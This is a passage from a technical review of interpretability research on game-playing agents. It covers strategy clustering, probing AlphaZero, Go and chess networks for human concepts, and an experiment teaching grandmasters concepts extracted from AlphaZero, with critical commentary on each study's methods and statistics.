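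The automatic method clusters the click sequences and fits a simple policy to each cluster. It generates example clicks from these policies, searches for a logical formula that describes them and translates the formula into English. One resulting instruction was to click on unobserved outermost nodes until all are visible or one shows 48. The formulas use conditions from a set of more than 14,000, which the researchers generated from handwritten grammar rules. The method runs ten times and keeps a strategy if it appears in at least seven runs.

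| | Automatic method | Manual analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 days | About 120 days |
| Strategies reported | 5 | 79 |
| Share of planning operations covered | 51% | 100% |
| Average likelihood of a click | 0.31 | 0.43 |

About two weeks of the 20 days went into studying the problem and creating the vocabulary, and the computation took five days. Four of the five strategies matched ones on the manual list. These four make up only 5% of the list but covered about half of the participants' planning operations, almost entirely because two of them were very common. Skirzyński and colleagues report a recall of 40%, but they calculated it against only the ten manual strategies that appeared in at least one of 21 runs.

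The fifth strategy was to look at all the outermost nodes in a certain order. It resembled one on the manual list but lacked the condition for stopping early. The algorithm discards examples that are hard for it to describe, probably including those that would have shown when people stopped. The algorithm also missed one of the most frequent strategies because the vocabulary could not express it. The method therefore missed most of the rarer strategies and some of the detail, both of which may be needed in a study of experts.

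The automatic analysis may also have corrected the manual one. It assigned 31% of the data to a strategy of looking at neighbouring outermost nodes in turn, compared with only 0.36% in the manual analysis. The new description fitted those clicks much better, so Skirzyński and colleagues suspect that the manual analysis had counted many of them under a more general strategy.

Two complete repetitions had about an 80% chance of giving the same list. But the researchers chose the threshold of seven runs because it best matched the manual results. In a new game without a manual analysis, nobody could tune the threshold this way, and the method might do worse.

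Skirzyński and colleagues propose a similar experiment for chess, in which players try out possible continuations on a second board before they move. AlphaZero's search already leaves a record of the continuations it examines. With both records, researchers could compare how people and the program plan, as well as the moves they play.

### Recognising a player and describing the play

*Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against choosing the embedding that best identifies players. Researchers can use this criterion without a list of known strategies, because they always know who played. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared ways of embedding the policies of artificial players in Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two very small versions of poker.

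One of their encoders reads the record of a game and learns to give similar vectors to games by the same player. For two such games i and j, it reduces

−log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t)]

where z is a game's vector, sim is cosine similarity, t is a constant and k runs over all the other games in the batch. The loss falls when the two vectors become more similar to each other than to those of other players. Nothing in it requires the vector to contain how the player responds to a given hand, unless that helps to identify the player. Wang and colleagues compared this with an older encoder by Aditya Grover and colleagues, which has to identify the player and also predict the player's actions.

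In Leduc poker, a linear classifier using the identity-based encoder's vectors picked the right player out of 500 in 57.8% of cases, compared with 38.9% for the older encoder and 0.2% for guessing. The older encoder did better when Wang and colleagues used the vectors to predict how much a player would win. Against a random opponent, it reduced the squared error by 32.3% relative to always predicting the average, while the identity-based encoder reduced it by 27.8%. For games between two given players, the reductions were 18.7% and 8.6%.

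The differences in payoff prediction are less certain than those in identification. Over three training runs, only the difference for pairs of players in Leduc poker was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Payoff, like a game score, also shows little about how a player won. Still, much better identification did not lead to better prediction of results. An embedding for strategies should therefore be required to predict what the player does, even if this makes it worse at telling players apart.

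### Validating a set of strategies

Before comparing an agent with human experts, a researcher can test whether the clusters deserve to be called strategies. One test is to repeat the analysis with different random seeds and samples of games, and then apply each version to the same new segments. Let R be the share of pairs of segments on which two versions agree, meaning that both put the pair in one cluster or both separate it. The adjusted Rand index corrects this for chance:

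ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

where E is the agreement expected from random clusters of the same sizes. If two versions agree on 90% of pairs and chance would give 80%, the index is 0.5. A low value means that the list depends on the seed. A high one does not prove that the clusters are strategies, because the crashed programs in MicroRTS would probably form a group every time.

Experts should also name the clusters without knowing who played, which cluster a clip belongs to or what anyone else called it. Two of them can first agree on a set of labels using some of the clips, then label the rest independently. Cohen's kappa, (a − e) / (1 − e), compares their agreement a with the agreement e expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of clips and 50% agreement is expected by chance, kappa is 0.6. Some of the clips should come from randomly assembled groups, to show how readily the experts find a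 common strategy where there is none. Replaying all clips in the same visual style also helps, so that shaky human aim doesn't reveal the player.

A strategy should also help to predict what comes next. The researcher assigns a cluster from the first part of a game and compares two models of the following actions, one of which knows the cluster. Both models see the current state and the recent actions. The benefit per action is the average of

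log₂ [p(action | state, recent play, cluster) / p(action | state, recent play)]

If knowing the cluster raises the probability of the actual action from 0.25 to 0.5, the benefit is one bit. The cluster must be assigned from earlier play only, since otherwise it may already reflect the action being predicted. The test should also use players who were not in the training data, because a cluster might otherwise identify a person whose habits the model has learned. The click likelihoods that Skirzyński and colleagues report do not meet this standard, because their method found the strategies in the same participants' data.

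The most direct test is to script players with known strategies and see whether the method recovers them. Sequeira and colleagues' handwritten expert was a step in this direction. A stricter version would have one person write the scripts and another, who has not seen them, choose the features and run the analysis. Some scripts should share a strategy but differ in reaction time and aim, and others should do the reverse, so that a method that groups players by speed will visibly fail.

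Scripted players are more regular than people, so the scripts should also make random errors at several rates. Suppose the method recovers the planted strategies when 10% of actions are random but not when 30% are. If the human experts play about as irregularly as the scripts with 30% random actions, the method's failure to find a strategy in their games is no evidence that they lack one.

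## Testing chess and Go networks for human concepts

Probing starts with a named concept, whereas clustering produces groups that someone must then name. Researchers take an idea that chess or Go players already use, such as king safety, and test whether they can read it from a network's activations. Most of this work uses board games because a computer can often calculate from the position alone whether a concept applies.

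### How a probe works

A chess player who still has both bishops, one on light squares and one on dark, has the "bishop pair", which players generally count as a small advantage. McGrath and colleagues use it to illustrate their definition of a concept, which is any function c that turns a position z₀ into a number:

c(z₀) = 1 if the player to move has the bishop pair, and 0 otherwise

The researcher calculates this label for many thousands of positions, feeds the positions to the trained network and records the activation vector z_d at layer d. The probe is a small model g that predicts the label from that vector. For a concept with many values, such as a score for how freely the pieces can move, it is a linear regression:

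g(z_d) = **w**·z_d + b

For a yes-or-no concept such as the bishop pair, it is a logistic regression like the 200 probes in the Capture the Flag study. Training adjusts only the probe, never the network, and looks for the weights **w** that minimise

average of (g(z_d) − c(z₀))² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a few of the activations. The constant λ sets the strength of this effect.

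The researcher then tests the probe on new positions. McGrath and colleagues score yes-or-no concepts by the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. For the other concepts they use

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average has an r² of 0.

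A probe's score means little without a baseline. For example, a linear model that reads the raw board can detect the bishop pair by counting bishops. It will be right except in the rare positions where a player has promoted a pawn and has two bishops on the same colour. A near-perfect score for this concept would therefore be no evidence that the network had learned anything. McGrath and colleagues fitted the same probes to the raw input and to the activations of the untrained network, with random weights. They also tried random labels, for which the score was zero everywhere.

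### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath and colleagues released their AlphaZero study as a preprint in 2021 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. AlphaZero learned from self-play alone, so it could only have learned human concepts by playing the game. The researchers trained it for a million steps, saved versions along the way and fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and version.

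Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, where programmers had encoded human ideas such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers programmed another 116, including whether the player is in check, can capture the queen or has a pawn pinned to the king. They took the positions from 100,000 human games. For the concepts with many values, they used 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for testing. That is fewer than two positions per game, even including the validation set, so the probes can't have succeeded by matching near-identical positions from the same game.

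For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw input, on the untrained network, and on the network during its first 32,000 or so training steps. Later in training, the scores rose quickly over the first layers and levelled off around the tenth of the network's 20 blocks. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network finishes the calculations relevant to these concepts fairly early, and that the later blocks select the move or compute something outside the list of tested concepts. They also used an algorithm to break the activations down into recurring patterns, most of which remain unexplained in the later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the 2025 version of Schut and colleagues' work, addresses such material directly by searching for concepts that human players do not have.

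Linear probes got better at predicting Stockfish's threats score from AlphaZero's activations during training, then got worse as AlphaZero grew stronger. After about 100,000 training steps, the material score also became harder to predict from the later layers. The network may have replaced these rather crude measures with better ones, or stopped keeping them in a form that a linear probe can read. Probes for whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move grew more accurate from layer to layer throughout the network, which suggests that AlphaZero looks ahead a little.

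The labels are also programmers' versions of human concepts. When McGrath and colleagues examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, they found 12 positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did. White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such exchanges because its search handles them separately, but the researchers suspect that AlphaZero's network has to take them into account. If so, the errors arise because Stockfish separates evaluation from search, whereas a grandmaster judging those positions would certainly notice that White could take the queen.

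To find out which concepts matter for AlphaZero's judgement, the researchers fitted a model in the opposite direction, from the concepts to the network's estimate of the outcome:

v̂ = tanh(**w**·**c**(z₀) + b)

Here **c** is a list of concept values, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the list contained only the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the weights approached the piece values in beginners' books after 128,000 steps. With six Stockfish concepts, material and space began to matter at about 2,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats followed after 8,000 steps and gained most of their weight after 32,000.

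The sixth concept was imbalance, Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, including the bishop pair. Its weight stayed close to zero. Probes could detect imbalance in the early layers but not in the last layer before the outputs, so the network apparently computes it, or something close to it, but makes little use of it when estimating the result.

### Openings over training and over five centuries

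Besides probing AlphaZero's representations, McGrath and colleagues compared its first moves during training with those in human games recorded since about 1400, using entropy to measure how varied each set of moves was. An untrained network gives all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, which corresponds to an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves.

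Human openings instead became more varied over time. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly everyone in the records moved the king's pawn two squares (1. e4), and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level games, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves. So AlphaZero did not repeat the history of human openings. The comparison is a bit uneven because the records contain the collective knowledge of fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's history includes its time as a beginner. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the difference holds for people and networks in general.

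They also found large differences between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, Black has two main replies to White's third move, which many experts today consider equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights:

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
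| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Someone who saw only the second run might have concluded that AlphaZero "prefers" the Berlin defence and looked for a reason in its style. As with the maps, a difference between an agent and human experts is worth explaining only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same agent.

The timing of the openings is more suggestive. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the total probability the network gave to the four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%, roughly when many concepts became readable from its activations. McGrath and colleagues hypothesise that the network by then had the concepts it needed to recognise good openings. But a quickly improving network will improve at many things at once, so the timing alone can't show that one change caused the other.

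### Kramnik's assessment

Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study and world champion from 2000 to 2007, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. Each version played 100 games against the next. He assessed these games before seeing the study's other results.

The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against its predecessor. Kramnik thought the predecessor had only a crude understanding of material and came out of exchanges with too few pieces. The version from 64,000 steps won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought it was somewhat stronger at everything, but mainly at judging king safety in unbalanced positions, where its opponent underestimated attacks and overrated its own. By 128,000 steps AlphaZero was much better at recognizing which attacks would fail. It sometimes accepted material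 that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra pieces. Kramnik saw less of a difference in positional play and endgames.

This order, with material first and king safety later, agrees with the model of AlphaZero's value estimates. The agreement has some value because Kramnik judged the games rather than the activations, though he was a member of the team and therefore not an independent judge. He compared versions of AlphaZero with one another, so his assessment describes how the program improved in terms a chess player would use, but doesn't show whether the finished program plays like a grandmaster.

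### Go terms in human commentary

Stockfish can supply labels for chess, but nobody has a reliable formula for many of the ideas that Go players use. Players recognise *sente*, roughly the initiative, without agreeing on an exact definition. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) therefore took their labels from written comments. They used 9,524 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers, from amateurs to professionals, had commented on the games of weaker players. For each of the 30 most common Go terms, they used a probe to predict from the network's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term.

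They tested two networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached a good amateur level. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger open-source program trained by reinforcement learning, like AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero. The table gives AUC scores, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
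| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that keeps two groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Demand an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than 60 control words from the same comments. They were also easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained network of the same design. The scores are low partly because the comments are noisy. A reviewer may mention a pattern that never occurred in the game, or may not mention an atari that both players can see. For four patterns that a program can detect by rule, such as walls of stones, the average AUC was 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms in the comments.

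The rule-based patterns were easiest to detect in the early layers, and the commentary terms in the later ones. Tomlin and colleagues infer from this that the later layers encode abstractions similar to those in the comments. Labels taken from the comments come closer to human thinking than a formula can, because they record what a person considered worth mentioning. But the two networks' scores were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97, even though only one had learned from human moves and one was far stronger than the other. The probes therefore did not measure what separates an amateur's play from a top program's.

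### What a high probe score can mean

A large enough probe, given a complete description of the board, can learn to detect check, or anything else that the position determines, without any help from the network. McGrath and colleagues therefore use sparse linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, and compare the results with those from an untrained network and the raw input. If a probe succeeds on the trained network but fails on both baselines, training must have made the difference. The researchers add that a network can only make information already in the input easier to extract, and cannot create new information about the position. A high score thus shows that a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the concept, not that the network understands it.

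Concepts also occur together. In the Go comments, the control word "opponents" reached AUCs of 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms, probably because reviewers tend to use it in certain kinds of position. A probe for one chess concept could likewise be detecting another that usually accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that such methods show correlation, not causation. Their model of the value estimate partly addresses this by including several concepts at once, so that each weight reflects what its concept adds to the others, but it can't correct for concepts that aren't included.

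A stricter test compares positions that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) built 1,000 pairs of Go positions that differ in the placement of a single stone, so that a certain move gives atari in one position but not the other. They tested LoGos, a language model trained on expert Go material and then by reinforcement learning, after training it further on terms, win rates and human comments. They judged it by its answers and did not probe its activations. It got both positions right in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" for both. A test on unmatched positions would have hidden much of this weakness, because moves that give atari usually look different from moves that don't. Nobody seems to have tested AlphaZero's probes on pairs like these, although the method would suit chess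 just as well.

A network may also encode a concept without acting on it, as DQN did with the divers in Seaquest. Chen and colleagues cite a study of the board game Hex by Charles Lovering and others, in which an agent encoded which cells no longer mattered but still played on them. The imbalance score in AlphaZero may be another case.

The clearest evidence comes from Maia-2, a chess network trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. Users can set the rating to make it play like a beginner or a strong club player without changing its weights. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one. In these positions, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% at ratings from 1800 to 1999. Yet the average accuracy of probes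 for 172 chess concepts stayed at about 96% across ratings, and probes fitted at one rating also worked at the others.

Some of that stability follows from Maia-2's design. The first part of the network processes the board before the rating has any effect, and its output can pass to the later layers. The network also uses the same weights for every rating, so training does not push it to unlearn a concept for beginners. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer to choose the best move, accuracy at the lowest ratings rose to 82.8%, which suggests that the earlier layers already contained the information needed for good moves. However, the retrained layer was trained on the correct answers, much as a probe is, and the researchers point out that the result does not show where in the network Maia-2 adjusts its level of play.

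The same network can contain the same chess concepts whether it plays like a novice or like a much better player. Finding human concepts in AlphaZero is therefore compatible with almost any style of play, which seriously limits the finding's use in comparisons with experts.

### Standard chess and Chess960

In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless, but controlling the centre still helps. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) uses this variant to test whether a network's concepts still apply in unfamiliar positions. The network is a transformer, the design also used in language models, with 270 million parameters. It learned by copying the evaluations of a strong chess engine, not by reinforcement learning. Without search, it plays standard chess at grandmaster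 level but is much weaker at Chess960.

The researchers chose six strategic concepts, including knight outposts, open files and control of the centre. For standard chess, they used labelled positions from an existing test suite. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on Chess960 for all six concepts and all three kinds of probe, by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. A sparse linear probe for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, and one for centre control from 77.2% to 72.9%. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%, which is more than its results support.

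Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. The drop in accuracy on Chess960 fits that explanation, but it could also come from the probes, which had only seen standard positions, or from the labels, since different experts chose the two sets. Training the probes on Chess960 should have removed the first problem. The logistic regression probes then did even worse for all six concepts, perhaps because at most 240 positions are very few for fitting weights to 1,024 activations. The main results don't include probes on the raw board or on an untrained network. If those probes lost as much accuracy on Chess960, the positions would explain the drop, not anything the network had learned.

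The researchers also found that the concepts were easiest to read in layers 2 to 5, with accuracies of about 70–85%. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to 50–65%. They describe the deeper layers as increasingly "alien" and argue that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. That seems to me a misreading, because layers are successive steps in one calculation and the network's strength doesn't change from one to the next.

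A late layer may also drop a concept once the network has used it. Scores don't always fall in the later layers, though. For many of AlphaZero's concepts they levelled off, and the Go terms were easiest to decode from the later layers.

### Features of chess transformers

A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to test for. Instead, in two studies from 2026, an algorithm first splits a network's activations into *features*, and people then look at what each one responds to.

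Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero whose networks learn from self-play games. One of their tools is the *transcoder*, which learns to imitate a part of the network in two steps:

**z** = Top-K(W**x** + **b**)

**ŷ** = V**z** + **b**′

Here **x** is the input to that part of the network and **ŷ** is the approximation of its output. Top-K keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of **z** is a feature, and because only a few can be active at once, a feature tends to represent something more specific than an ordinary unit does. A similar tool handles the attention layers, which pass information between squares.

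Three chess players, with ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored the features from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for how consistently they responded to the same thing, compared with 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for the network's ordinary units. The ordinary units serve as a baseline, which the human ratings of clusters from Jumper and Ninja lacked. The players also scored complexity, where transcoder features averaged only 2.25 and attention features 2.54. Most features seem to represent fairly simple things rather than plans.

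Lin and colleagues checked their descriptions of selected features by writing a rule for each. *Precision* is the share of a feature's activations for which the rule holds, and *recall* is the share of cases covered by the rule in which the feature is active. A feature for pieces that a pawn can capture had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 86.6%. One for squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate had a precision of 67.0% and a recall of 10.0%, so a third of its activations did not fit the description and it was inactive for nine tenths of the threats. The researchers attribute low recall to the tendency of such methods to split one concept among several features. That may well be right, but it would make the name "queen checkmate threat" too broad for this feature. Because the researchers selected the examples, the results don't show how many of Leela's features have a clear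 meaning.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair sample by describing the first 20 features from each layer of their transcoder, where the features are in arbitrary order. They found that many respond to forks, pins and other familiar tactics, although they wrote the descriptions themselves and had no outside players rate them. Their network, Maia-3, learned to predict moves from human online games, so finding human tactics in it is much less surprising than finding them in Leela, which had to discover them.

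In the same study, Monroe and colleagues used one network design for both Maia-3 and a version of Leela that learned from recorded self-play games, so researchers could also compare the two kinds of training. They could set Maia-3 to a high rating, extract features from both networks on the same positions, and see which tactics each network distinguishes from one another. Differences in the features would be less likely to come from the network design, although Maia-3 would still be only a model of human moves.

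## Teaching grandmasters concepts found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for a list of known chess concepts in AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues searched it for concepts without such a list, then tested whether four grandmasters could learn these concepts from examples. Their work appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

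### The spectral comparison

The researchers decided which layers to search by comparing the range of activations that AlphaZero's games and human games produce. They passed positions from AlphaZero's games through its network and stacked each layer's activation vectors in a matrix **Z**ᵃ, with one row for each position and one column for each unit. **Z**ʰ contains the same network's activations for positions from grandmaster games.

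The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span. A matrix with rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) has rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the other two. Schut and colleagues treat the rank informally as a proxy for the number of concepts. They used 17,184 positions, more than any layer has units, so that the number of positions would not limit the rank.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
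|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19, the last layer of the network's main part, and about 3% more in layer 23, which helps choose the move. The researchers focused on these two layers.

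The difference might arise because AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones and contain more varied positions. The researchers reject this explanation because the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. Their argument is incomplete, because input rank does not measure how many different combinations of pieces appear. Two collections of positions can have the same input rank even if one contains many more combinations, and a nonlinear network can turn those combinations into new directions.

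A new direction also may not represent useful knowledge. AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its network may distinguish finer details in positions like those, including details that don't help it win. Both matrices describe how AlphaZero encodes positions, so neither shows how the grandmasters think. Comparing two samples of human games in the same way would at least show whether a difference of 5% is unusual.

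### Extracting a concept vector

The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They took two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61%. They then selected positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves.

From each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones, which have lower value estimates or fewer visits. If two lines had similar values and visit counts, the researchers ignored the pair, because AlphaZero might have chosen between them almost arbitrarily. For the remaining lines they recorded the activations and solved

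minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v**·**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**ₜ,ⱼ⁻ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here **v** is the concept vector, and **v**·**z** measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations **z**. The plus sign marks the preferred line, and the minus sign marks an inferior one. T is the length of the lines, t is the number of moves played so far, and j is the point where the inferior line branches off, up to a limit J. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of each inferior line. If the concept is something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

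Minimising ‖**v**‖₁, the sum of the entries' absolute values, keeps the vector sparse, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a "unit of knowledge" without irrelevant parts. As written, the constraint also allows a vector of all zeros, so a working version must require some minimum difference. Suppose that minimum is 1, and the activations are (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the inferior one. The vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, −1) both satisfy the constraint, but ‖**v**‖₁ is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, so minimising it selects (0.5, 0).

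The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall. But finding a solution is weak evidence of a concept, because the vector has 16,384 entries in layers 19 and 23 and one search supplies far fewer inequalities, which some vector will nearly always satisfy. Using inferior lines that branch off at several points narrows the choice of vector, and the researchers expected this to reduce noise and the risk of mixing several concepts in one vector.

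A concept should also apply to more than one position. The researchers ran AlphaZero's search on other positions and kept those where the same vector satisfied the inequalities. They called these *prototypes* of the concept and later used them as puzzles for the grandmasters.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers first used another network as the student. For each concept they chose the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student on some of the prototypes by reducing

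Σₓ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where π(x) is a network's list of move probabilities in position x. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, also used in t-SNE, falls as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The researchers then counted how often the two networks chose the same move in prototypes that the student had not seen.

As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the control students did, so part of what they learned was useful well beyond the concept.

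The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the rest, the researchers calculated a novelty score:

min_β ‖**v** − Σᵢ βᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖**v** − Σᵢ γᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖²

The vectors **u**ʰ and **u**ᵃ are basis vectors that a singular value decomposition extracts from the activations for human and AlphaZero games, respectively. Each term is the error in the best approximation of the concept vector by a combination of k basis vectors. If the error is 0.30 with the human basis vectors and 0.22 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.08. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

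The novelty score is biased towards AlphaZero's building blocks because the concept vectors also come from AlphaZero's games. Even a concept that every club player knows might fit them slightly better than it fits those from human games. Calculating the score for familiar concepts, such as the bishop pair, would show whether the filter rejects them. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical score because any description in words would resemble existing ideas, and because an old idea can be new in a particular kind of position.

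### Four grandmasters before and after study

The four participants were current or former holders of world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, in three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, without any help.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
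3. The grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned the puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
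| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

The published gain for the fourth grandmaster is 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16 rather than out of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

One puzzle shows what the players had to find. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. A few moves later, White can sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop. Beginners' books value the queen at 9 points and the two minor pieces together at 6, but White gains a lasting advantage because the pawn on h6 has weakened the black king's position, and the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on its original square.

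In another puzzle, AlphaZero moved its queen back to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers say most players would continue attacking the black king, but regrouping was the only plan that kept White's advantage. The grandmasters called such ideas from AlphaZero "clever" and "very nice", but also "not natural".

The researchers attribute the difference in play partly to people's habitual assumptions about which ideas suit which positions. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. The researchers also note that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas people may choose a move because their opponent is tired or short of time.

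The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to improve the pieces and restrict the opponent. A graph of its relations to known concepts linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Still, they admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and may have learned something that neither the grandmaster nor the researchers could put into words.

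### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The improvement is probably not just luck. If the phase made no difference and each player's puzzles were randomly divided between the two phases, the last phase would contain 24 or more of the 37 correct answers only about 2% of the time. But the first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers, and the fourth for only one. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole numbers and with this average, would give at least about 0.3. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for a larger study before drawing statistical conclusions.

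A real improvement could have causes other than the 13 concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's answers, a player might have learned to distrust the obvious move and look for quiet, strange ones. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already search for unusual ideas and are therefore harder to influence. That seems plausible for their normal analysis, but it doesn't settle the question here, because the first grandmaster initially solved none of the 12 puzzles and so had a strong reason to change approach after seeing the solutions.

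The human experiment had no control like the random positions in the network experiment. A simple control would have been to test each grandmaster on puzzles for concepts they had not studied, which the researchers already had because each grandmaster received different concepts. If a grandmaster had improved just as much on those puzzles, the gain would have come from general practice or a change of approach.

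Random assignment also can't guarantee that two sets of four puzzles are equally difficult. The researchers list varying difficulty and overthinking among the possible influences on the scores. If two players had studied each concept and started with opposite sets, differences in difficulty would have largely cancelled out. The researchers preferred to cover more concepts because the players had little time and they could not know in advance which concepts people could learn.

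Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct is also a problem because a grandmaster may find a different move that is nearly as good, or play AlphaZero's move for a different reason. A separate engine could measure how much each answer worsens the position, to distinguish serious mistakes from small differences in preference. The grandmasters' written thoughts, which the researchers collected, could help identify players who found the right move for the wrong reason.

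The researchers searched for concepts in positions where even a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred another move, so missing AlphaZero's choice in these positions is not specific to humans. The grandmasters' low initial scores therefore do not measure how often they agree with AlphaZero in ordinary games. After studying, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles.

### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

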